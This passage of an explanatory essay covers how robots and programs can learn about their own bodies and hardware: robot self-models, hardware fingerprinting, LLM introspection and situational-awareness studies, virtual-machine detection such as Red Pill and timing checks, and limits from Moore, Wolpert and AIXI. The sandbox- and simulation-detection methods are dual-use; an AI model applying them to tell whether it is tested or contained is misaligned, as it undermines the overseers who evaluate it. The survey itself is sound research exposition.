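Chen and Tan tested whether separate measurements were needed, using a simulated seven-joint arm. They made two versions of the model with the same blobs and labels, one with axes estimated from images and the other with axes from measurements of the end of the arm. The two versions produced about equally good pictures. The version with measured axes scored 0.55 decibels higher on a white background, and the version with image-based axes scored 0.19 decibels higher on a black one. But the average error in the position of the end of the arm was 34.19 millimetres with the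 image-based axes and 2.49 millimetres with the measured ones.

One reason is that some movements barely change the image. A plain cylinder looks the same when it turns about its long axis, and one link of this arm was almost such a cylinder. Planning inside the model doesn't reveal the error either. For a set of reaching targets, both versions of the model found joint angles that they predicted would put the arm within about 0.03 millimetres of the target. When the simulated arm moved to those angles, it missed by 7.6 millimetres on average with the image-based axes and 2.3 millimetres with the measured ones.

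On a real six-joint arm, the self-model's median position error over 15 poses was 6.4 millimetres. The manufacturer's model, which the researchers had aligned with the same measuring system, had a median error of 11.7 millimetres. The self-model was more accurate in 13 of the 15 poses.

In reaching, however, the manufacturer's model had the smaller median error, 4.8 millimetres against the self-model's 6.0, on the 12 targets for which both models produced usable joint angles. The self-model produced usable angles for 14 of the 15 targets and the manufacturer's model for 12, but the two used different solving programs, which may explain the difference. The evidence that learning improves on a well-calibrated manufacturer's model is therefore mixed, and it comes from one undamaged arm whose joints stayed within 20 degrees of zero in these tests.

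The robot also needed a lot of outside help. Chen and Tan supplied calibrated cameras, outlines of the robot and the order in which its joints connect. An external camera tracked the marker on the end of the arm.

In simulation, they also examined how many marker measurements are necessary to fit all seven axes at once. Each axis has four unknowns, two for its direction and two for its position. Another 12 describe how the marker is mounted and how the model lines up with the measuring system. Six of the total are redundant, because moving the whole coordinate system changes nothing physical:

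7 × 4 + 12 − 6 = 34

Each measurement of the marker's position and orientation gives six numbers, so at least six measurements are needed. Four measurements gave unstable results, and eight gave errors below a millimetre when there was no noise.

### What the body model leaves out

All the models learned from images describe shape and position. They predict where the body will be from its joint angles, but don't predict the forces that move it. An overheating motor can still reach the right angle, so the model's predictions remain correct until the motor fails. Hu and colleagues leave sensors for joint torque and motor current to future work.

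The models also omit the controller and the computer that runs it. Chen and colleagues' program could report a broken motor, but the actual fault was a disconnected cable. A burnt-out motor, or a software error that always commanded 90 degrees, could have produced the same images. To tell these faults apart, the robot would need other data, such as a motor temperature reading or a log of the commands that reached the motor.

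## What a program can find out about the computer it runs on

A robot can point a camera at its own arm, but the command-line program has no comparable way to observe its processor and has to rely on the text and numbers it receives through its ordinary channels.

A program could know three things about itself. It could know which program it is, such as Claude Opus 4.1, a language model made by Anthropic. It could know something about its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while it processes a sentence. Or it could know which physical machine runs it, such as a particular NVIDIA chip in a particular data centre. Knowing one of these is not enough to work out the others, because copies of one model run on different chips, one chip can run many models, and the internal activity changes with every sentence.

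Theories of learning do little to explain how a program can find out about the computer it runs on. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* points out that the leading formal models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world.

### Four routes

The simplest way for a program to learn what computer it runs on is for someone to tell it. For example, a developer might write "You are running on an NVIDIA H100" in the instructions that a language model receives before each conversation. The model then depends on the developer, who may be mistaken or lying. The sentence may also be out of date because the company has since moved the model to other machines.

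The program can also query the operating system. On Linux, `lscpu` prints the processor's name and the number of cores. Whoever administers the machine controls this output and can make a virtual machine report any processor name. A language model's terminal may also be on a different machine from the model.

A third method is to measure time and resources. Suppose a calculation takes at least two seconds on one chip and at least four on another, and the program measures four. It may be running on the slower chip, or on the faster one while another program uses half the processor's time. The operating system supplies the clock and decides how much processor time and memory each program gets, so it determines much of what the program measures. A language model on its own has no clock. A slower chip delays its output, but the text it receives doesn't include that delay.

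Finally, the program can do a calculation that gives different results on different machines and compare its result with a reference list. The comparison depends on both whoever compiled the list and the software that does the calculation. The list may be out of date, or an unlisted machine may give the same result as a listed one.

### How the order of addition can reveal a platform

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

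(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.01

In the first line, 1.004 rounds to 1.00 both times, so the two small numbers disappear. In the second, their sum is large enough to change the last digit. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order.

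The difference can be larger when big numbers cancel. On the three-digit machine, working out 100 + 0.4 − 100 from left to right gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100. Computing 100 − 100 first and then adding 0.4 gives 0.4. If this sum were a language model's score for the word "yes", and "no" scored 0.2, then "no" would score higher with the first order and "yes" with the second.

Chips that run language models divide long sums among many small processing units, and different chips and software divide them differently. Suppose platform A adds from left to right and platform B adds the small numbers first. An observer who has tested both can send the first three numbers to an unknown machine, receive 1.01 and infer that it is B. The program on that machine has the same result but can't tell from 1.01 alone which platform produced it. With the observer's list of each platform's results, it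 could make the same inference, but both would be wrong if the machine were a third platform that adds in B's order.

The same thing happens with real models. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when one model was asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, its scores for "yes" and "no" varied with the chip and the software running it. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, can rank a different prediction first on a different chip, even with the same starting number for its random choices.

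Customers who pay for a model on an expensive chip usually can't check which chip they get, so outside observers have a practical reason to exploit these differences. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses a model's inputs and outputs to identify the hardware and software it runs on. When testers had access to the model itself (a white-box setting), the method distinguished between chips with 83.9 to 100 per cent accuracy.

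Such inferences can go wrong because the chip is only one source of variation. *Grounded Inference* (2026) cites research in which a model's benchmark score on identical hardware rose or fell by up to 16.6 percentage points when only the serving software changed. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that language-model services give varying outputs even when they always choose the highest-scoring word. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company attributes this mainly to server load. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can affect the arithmetic. This happens on every common type of chip, so an observer could mistake a busy server for a different processor.

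### What training can teach a model about its host

A language model can learn a lot about chips from text, including how fast they are and which companies use them. But it cannot learn from training which chip will run it, because the developer assigns machines afterwards and may change them at any time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs.

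Training can give a model at best a good guess about which chip it is running on. Suppose the training data includes a company's announcement that it will handle 60 per cent of requests on NVIDIA chips and 40 per cent on TPUs. A model that always answers "NVIDIA" will be right 60 per cent of the time, but the copies on TPUs will give the same wrong answer because they had the same training.

The postmortem also suggests how little a model could learn from hardware and software faults. In one case, some steps of a calculation on TPUs used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they gave different results for which word was most probable. Sometimes the system dropped the most probable word from consideration. The model then continues from the word the system chose, but it never receives the scores as input.

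Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A model could detect a Thai word in its own earlier text, but couldn't determine from the word whether the cause was a server fault, a random choice or bad training. Even Anthropic's engineers, with access to the servers, struggled to find the causes. Users started reporting problems in early August 2025, and the company began investigating in late August. One bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

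### Whether models know which model they are

Developers know a model's name when they train it, so they can teach it that name, but the results are mixed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) questioned four models about their identity without a chat interface that might supply their names. These were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They named the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. Two models without this reasoning step, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were much easier to confuse about their identity.

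Misleading prompts can also make models misstate who developed them. *STEMMA* (2026) used such prompts, and when models named the wrong developer, it was usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. One plausible reason is that these companies' chatbots appear so often in text on the internet.

Trainers can change much more of a model's self-conception than its name. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on plain statements about what they are and found that the new self-conceptions carried over to situations the training had never mentioned, including ones that tested whether a model treats an identical copy as itself. So a model's description of itself depends heavily on what its trainers wrote, as with the first route to knowledge of the hardware.

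A model might do better by recognising its own writing, but the evidence conflicts. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), two earlier studies found that models recognise their own text more often than chance, while a study of ten models found that they rarely do. Outside classifiers can accurately match text to the model that wrote it. As with the chips, an observer who can compare many models has an advantage over the model itself.

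The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), a broader test described in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), tests whether models know facts about their training and deployment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes the evidence in this area as conflicted. A model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised it, and scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with general ability. The review gives considerable weight to a 2025 study in which models failed tests of situational awareness. A model's correct answer about itself may therefore be something it learned to say, though this doesn't mean that its statements about itself are usually false.

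### Asking a model about its own activity

Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model that accurately describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" may have learned the description in training without inspecting anything. To test whether a model's reports depend on its internal state, Lindsey changed that state and asked the model about it. Anthropic first published the study in 2025.

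For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words. The result, in this example, was a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity while it answered a different prompt, which explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. To succeed, the model had to name the right concept and report the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from reading its own reply.

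At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. In one trial with the injected concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, which showed the concept's influence. Stronger injections often made the replies incoherent.

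Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier internal activity when it isn't asked to introspect. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into one of the model's replies and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for that word into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model tended to say it had meant it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the internal activity.

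Two later studies repeated the injection test on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 in its main experiments.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
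| Qwen3-235B | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The studies used different injection strengths and layers, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The last two rows are comparable and suggest that training Gemma to refuse some requests also suppressed correct reports. Before any chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, whose developers released every stage of training, the ability to tell whether there was an injection appeared at the stage that trained it on comparisons of better and worse answers.

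*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traced how Gemma produces its reports. Some parts of the network respond to an injection and suppress other parts that normally make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts in later layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a signal of the injection appears in the middle layers and weakens before the output, so a model's answers may understate what its activity contains.

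### What the reports are evidence of

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers, but smaller models can fail the check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections in Llama 3.1 8B raised the score for "yes" just as much on questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?". Lederman and Mahowald found a weaker effect in Qwen. With injections at one of the layers where it did best, the model claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

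Models also often detect an injection without identifying it. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 75 per cent of the time. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then makes up what it was.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections specifically. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed the original test, often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell manipulated text from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models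 may be reacting to anything unusual, though they allow that training could probably teach the distinction. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites a model that was trained to report injections and did so accurately, without false alarms, for concepts outside its training.

The task may also be easier than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity during one of nine numbered sentences and asked it which one. They also trained a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

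| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The disturbance leaves an obvious trace even in a network with random weights. The model later learns to use a trace like this in its answer. That is a real ability, since the input text contains no clue, but it doesn't require general access to the network's workings. It also depends on the set-up. When the researchers disturbed the finished model at a later layer, its accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent.

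### From internal activity to the chip

Even a future model that passed all these tests and could report its internal activity perfectly would have access only to the numbers in its computation, and different chips can compute the same numbers. The bread pattern is a list of numbers that software adds to other numbers. If a TPU and an NVIDIA chip did this arithmetic identically, the model would give the same report on both, and on a simulated chip too.

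In practice the arithmetic differs slightly between machines, so a model's activity may contain faint traces of the hardware. These traces are much smaller than the disturbances in the injection experiments. Rounding a number to the 16-bit format in Anthropic's postmortem changes it by at most about 0.4 per cent, while Rubin and colleagues' main injections were four times the size of the model's typical activity, or about a thousand times larger than the maximum rounding change. Rounding differences can build up across layers, but the experiments didn't test whether a model could report them. To link such a trace to a chip, the model would also need reference results from other machines.

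A faulty memory chip might disturb a model's activity enough for the model to report something unusual. The report could be correct without identifying the cause, because a software error or a researcher could produce the same disturbance.

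## What an agent cannot learn about its own hardware

Some gaps in what a program can learn about its computer are practical. For example, it could recognise more chips if it had a longer list of reference results. Other gaps would remain even with unlimited time and computing power. The results that establish these limits all depend on assumptions, and several prove less than people often think.

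### Different machines with the same outputs

Suppose a sealed box has one button and one lamp. The lamp is off at first, and each press turns it on or off. The box might contain a switch with two states, or a counter that repeatedly goes from 0 to 3 and lights the lamp on odd numbers.

| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, if the box holds a switch | off | on | off | on | off | on |
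| Number on the counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp, if the box holds a counter | off | on | off | on | off | on |

Every press switches the count between even and odd, so the two lamps will always match. The machines are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Nobody can find out which one is in the box by pressing the button.

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore published a general study of such experiments on machines with a finite number of states. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. States that no experiment can tell apart can count as one. In the counter, states 0 and 2 merge and states 1 and 3 merge, which leaves the switch. This reduced machine is the most that an observer can learn from the outputs.

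Even that much requires some outside information. A box might behave like a switch for a million presses and then jam. Moore proved that after any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently later. An observer who knows the maximum number of states the machine can have is able to rule out such alternatives. If two machines have six states between them and ever differ, they must differ within five readings of the lamp, one at the start and one after each of four presses.

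The same applies to a processor, which can add numbers with many different circuits. If two circuits always give the same sums, a program with no information about their speed, heat or power use cannot learn which one it is running on. It can still learn about any feature of the hardware that affects its inputs. An engineer with a power meter can also compare how much power the two circuits draw, which may well differ.

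### Experiments that destroy evidence

Moore also found that an observer may be unable to identify a machine's starting state even if some experiment could separate any two of its states. This machine, modelled on his example, has a lamp and two buttons:

| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
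| D | on | B | B |

If the lamp is off, the machine is in A, B or C. Pressing button 0 turns the lamp on if the machine was in A or C, which distinguishes them from B. But A and C both lead to D, so no later experiment can reveal which one it was. Pressing button 1 first distinguishes C from A and B, but then A and B both lead to C. Either first press therefore makes it impossible to distinguish one pair of starting states. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in quantum physics, although his machines are classical.

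Two copies of the machine in the same starting state would solve the problem, because the observer could press a different button on each. A saved snapshot also works, as with the virtual machines that Nguyen and colleagues restored after each trial action. But if a program is testing its own computer, restoring the computer also erases the program's memory of the first result, so it would have to store that result somewhere the restoration doesn't affect.

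### Why a program cannot rule out a simulated machine

In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out the conditions that software, which they called a virtual machine monitor, must meet to provide a virtual machine. Their equivalence condition is that any program must behave under the monitor as it would running directly on the original machine, with two exceptions. The program's timing may change, because the monitor takes up time when it intervenes, and the program may have less memory or other resources available. They also required that most instructions run directly on the real processor, and that the monitor stay in control of the resources.

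The monitor has to intercept any instruction that would reveal its presence or interfere with its control. Suppose a program runs an instruction that reads where its memory begins. The true address might be 5,000, but the program would get 0 on a machine of its own. The processor stops the program and hands control to the monitor, which supplies the 0. Popek and Goldberg proved that a monitor is possible if the processor hands over control in this way for every such instruction.

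If the monitor fails to intercept even one of these instructions, the program may be able to detect it. In 2004, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska published Red Pill, a very short program that detected monitors on Intel processors by reading the address of a system table. Virtual machines at the time kept this table in an unusual place. Later processors gave monitors a way to hide this difference.

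The timing exception gives the program another way to detect a monitor. Suppose an instruction takes 1 microsecond on the original machine and 20 under the monitor. A program that runs it a million times will take 20 seconds instead of 1, and can measure the difference if it has access to a real clock.

But a simulator that works out the effect of every instruction can also set the simulated clock, moving it forward after each instruction by the time the original machine would have taken. The program then reads 1 second on the clock, even if the simulator stopped for a year halfway through. Popek and Goldberg would not call this simulator a virtual machine monitor, because it doesn't run the instructions directly. Yet it meets their equivalence condition more fully than a monitor does, because it doesn't need the exception for timing. It doesn't need the exception for resources either, if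 the host computer has enough memory for everything the simulated machine is supposed to have.

The simulator also has to control every other source of information about time. If the program can contact an outside server, the dates on the server's messages will reveal the missing year unless the simulator changes them or simulates the server too.

A program therefore can't rule out a sufficiently thorough simulation, although it may detect a careless one. Some chips hold a secret key and use it to sign a report on what they are running. An outsider can verify the signature on another computer, but the program can't rely on its own check, because a simulator that controls its calculations could make a forged signature pass.

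### Programs that contain their own source code

It might seem that nothing can contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. For source code, this is wrong. The following Python program prints its own text exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a gap in it. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The program avoids an infinite regress by using the template twice, once as a layout and once as the text to insert. All general-purpose programming languages allow this, and a program can do more with its source code than print it, such as count its lines or search it for errors.

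A program's source code usually stays the same while it runs, but the state of the machine changes constantly. That state includes every value in memory and, at a finer level of detail, every voltage in the chips. Suppose a tiny computer has 8 bits of memory and uses 3 of them to record its own state. The memory can be in 256 states, but the record can take only 8 values, so each value has to stand for 32 states on average. A longer record could distinguish more states, but it could distinguish all 256 only by using all 8 bits, which would leave no memory for anything else.

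A short record can be complete if the state follows a known pattern. If five of eight bits are always zero, recording the other three is enough. A program can also inspect its memory one piece at a time, though some pieces may change while it reads the others. Or it can pause and copy all of its memory to a disk. It then has a full record of its memory as it was a moment ago, but not of the memory and the disk together.

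*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) generalised this point to physical observers. It proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system it is part of. The observer's conclusion has to be part of the observer's own state. The whole system includes more than the observer, so it has at least two states in which the observer is exactly the same. The observer draws the same conclusion in both and can't tell them apart. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or partly by chance.

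The result doesn't identify any particular part of the system that the observer can't measure. Two indistinguishable states might differ only in the position of a few atoms in the computer's case, and the result doesn't rule out someone else telling them apart. So it gives no reason to think a program could never find out whether its processor is overheating.

### Questions that defeat every answer

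Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, reviews a different kind of limit, which applies to observation, prediction, memory and control alike. Let U be the set of possible histories of a universe. An inference device has a setup X, which can include the question it is considering, and a conclusion Y, which is yes or no. Both depend on the history u, because the device is part of the universe. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, it has some setup x such that

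whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ

In other words, for every question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", some setup guarantees the right answer. Here is Wolpert's smallest example, with a computer's fan as the quantity:

| History | Setup | Answer | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | on |
| b | 2 | no | on |
| c | 1 | no | off |

Setup 1 always gives the right answer to "Is the fan on?" Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" is the right answer to "Is the fan off?" The device therefore meets the definition of inferring the state of the fan, even though its second answer could be right by luck. Because the definition is so lenient, failing to meet it is more significant.

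Wolpert's first theorem is that every device has some quantity it can't infer. The proof uses the device's own answer as the quantity. If someone asks the device "Is your answer no?", both "yes" and "no" are false. For example, a program that answers by writing 1 for yes or 0 for no in a certain memory cell can't correctly answer "Will this cell hold 0?" Neither more computing power nor complete knowledge of the laws of physics would help.

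A second device could read the cell. But Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices can't infer each other if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice's answer is yes, and ask Alice whether Bob's answer is no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. A debugging tool may thus be able to infer every answer a program gives, but then the program can't infer the tool's answers.

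Wolpert's first theorem shows that every device has a quantity it can't infer, though a different device might infer it, as Wolpert himself points out. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* overstates this result when it reports that he proved some quantities are beyond every device in the universe. The theorem applies even to a device that knows every law of nature, so it doesn't support a physicist's suggestion, cited in the article, that researchers can hope for no more than a "theory of almost everything".

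In the earlier *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) claimed only that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" to think that complete knowledge of the present would allow perfect prediction of the future. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told *Scientific American* that the basic point had always seemed obvious to him. This seems fair, though the formal version shows how little the result depends on physics.

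The theorems also allow a program to predict itself in many cases. If its work takes 60 seconds and announcing the finishing time takes 1 second, it can announce 61 seconds and be right. Wolpert cites control theory to make the same point against earlier claims that a prediction can't take account of its own effects. The theorems rule out a correct prediction only if the question makes every available answer wrong.

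### An agent that treats itself as outside the world

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of intelligence that no real computer could run. AIXI considers, roughly speaking, every environment that a program could simulate, and gives more weight to simpler ones. It adjusts the weights as it gains experience and chooses actions with the highest expected total reward. Its predictions have the form

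ξ(e | a) = Σ w_ν ν(e | a)

where a is a sequence of actions, e is the resulting sequence of observations and rewards, ν is a possible environment and w_ν is its initial weight.

Each hypothesis ν predicts what comes back after an action but takes the action as given. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but isn't part of the game. Suppose AIXI controls the robot arm and a falling mug damages the chip that chooses its actions. AIXI can represent an arm that no longer obeys its commands, but not a chip that has started to choose different commands, because its hypotheses don't cover where the commands come from. When it plans, it assumes that it will go on choosing the best actions whatever happens to the chip. It also can't consider an environment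 that contains a machine running AIXI, because computing AIXI is harder than computing any of the environments it considers.

One reply is that AIXI could learn from experience to protect its hardware. If low rewards usually follow knocks to the chip, it will learn to avoid knocks without a concept of a chip. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that AIXI can also take account of its own destruction. They define death as the point when observations stop. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one, and they interpret the missing part as the probability of death. For example, if an environment gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, the agent's probability of dying at that step is 0.1.

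Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI behaves as if death were a state with zero reward forever. Subtracting the same amount from every reward it earns while alive can therefore make it seek death, although such a change doesn't affect the best action in ordinary planning problems. Suppose an agent that knows its environment earns 0.5 at each step while it is alive. It will avoid certain death, because zero is worse. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, it earns −0.5 at each step and will seek death, because zero is now better.

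The rejoinder is that an agent can't learn much about fatal risks from experience, because all its experience is of surviving. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to a safe environment and one with a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. Its initial estimate of the risk is 5 per cent. After it survives 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous environment is

0.9²⁰ / (1 + 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.11

and the estimated risk is about 1.1 per cent. After 50 steps it is about 0.05 per cent, even if the true risk is still 10 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it actually follows approaches zero, whatever the true risk is. It may still expect other actions to be fatal, so it won't necessarily become reckless.

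Damage that changes AIXI's choices without killing it is harder to learn about. Suppose the damaged chip sends a bad command when an undamaged chip would have sent a good one. The history contains the bad command and its result, but AIXI's hypotheses don't predict its commands, so the history gives it no evidence that a fault produced this one. AIXI could learn that the command had a bad result, but not that it sent the command because a falling mug had damaged the chip.

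The obvious remedy is for the agent to also predict its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that do this by holding joint beliefs about themselves and their environment. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the simplest version, Joint AIXI, and show that it can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats the agent's last action. It fails only for certain sequences of actions that no program could generate, and it may never choose them. With a standard correction to its probabilities, Joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment.

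Wyeth and Hutter prefer another variant, reflective AIXI, which can consider environments that contain agents like itself but still requires unlimited computing power. These variants suggest that the original problem comes from how AIXI separates the agent from the world, not from a limit on all agents. Bongard's four-legged robot, for example, could represent damage to its own leg, though it had no model of damage to its controller.

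### What "computer" means inside a simulation

Suppose a program has only ever existed in a simulation and has learned the word "computer" from simulated computers. It may not even be able to use the word to refer to the machine that runs the simulation.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed a similar case, in which brains have always lived in a vat while a computer supplies all their experiences. Putnam's argument against the idea that we are such brains goes roughly as follows:

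1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if the speaker has the right sort of causal connection with things of that kind.
2. The brains' word "vat" has this connection with the vats in their simulated experience, not with the real vat.
3. When they say "We are brains in a vat", they are therefore saying that they are in a simulated vat.
4. They are not in a simulated vat, so what they say is false.

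The sentence is also false when ordinary people say it, since they aren't in a vat. Putnam concludes that nobody can say it truly. But this doesn't help a speaker find out whether they are in a vat, because brains in a vat could go through the same argument and reach the same conclusion.

The argument also applies only to brains that have always been in vats. Someone whom scientists put in a vat last night would still mean real vats by "vat". A language model in a simulated terminal is more like that person. If its word "computer" refers to real computers through the people who wrote its training text, as causal accounts of grounding allow, the word still refers to real computers when the model is in a simulation.

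David Chalmers argues in "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003) and *Reality+* (2022) that simulated objects are real objects made of bits. If someone who has always lived in a simulation says "There is a mug on the table", this can be true, because their words refer to a digital mug and a digital table. Most of their everyday beliefs would also be true, even if they were wrong about what mugs are ultimately made of, as people have been for most of history.

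Chalmers also holds that some words depend on structure rather than on what things are made of, and these words can apply both inside and outside a simulation. "Two" is a clear example, since two digital mugs are two in the same sense as two ordinary mugs. "Computer" seems to be similar. If it means a system that carries out programs, it also covers the outer machine, and the simulated program can truthfully say "A computer outside this world is running me". The word covers just the simulated machines if it means only the kind of object the program has encountered.

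The program could also use a description such as "whatever machine is running me" to refer to the outer machine without any contact with it, but it would lack information about that machine. Suppose `lscpu` reports eight cores and the outer machine has 128. The program's statement "My computer has eight cores" is then true of the simulated computer but false of the outer one. No command inside the simulation would reveal the difference unless the simulator exposed it.

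### What would remove each limit

| Limit | What it assumes | Outside evidence that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't tell behaviourally equivalent machines apart | It receives only the outputs on which the machines agree | A look inside the case, or a power meter whose readings differ |
| One test can destroy the evidence for another | There is only one machine, and the agent can't reset it | Results from a second copy in the same starting state |
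| A program can't rule out a perfect simulation of its machine | The simulator controls all the program's inputs, including the clock | A clock or message that the simulator can't alter |
| An observer can't distinguish every present state of a system that contains it | The observer's record is part of that system, and the rest can vary while the record stays the same | Measurements by someone outside the system, for as long as they keep the record outside it |
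| A device can't correctly answer "Is your answer no?" | It has to give its own answer, yes or no | A second device that reads the answer |
| AIXI can't represent damage to the process that chooses its actions | Its hypotheses take actions as given | None on its own, because designers would first have to change the hypotheses |
| Words learned in a simulation refer to simulated things | The agent has always been there, and the words get their meaning from contact with things | Enough contact with outside things for the words to acquire new uses |
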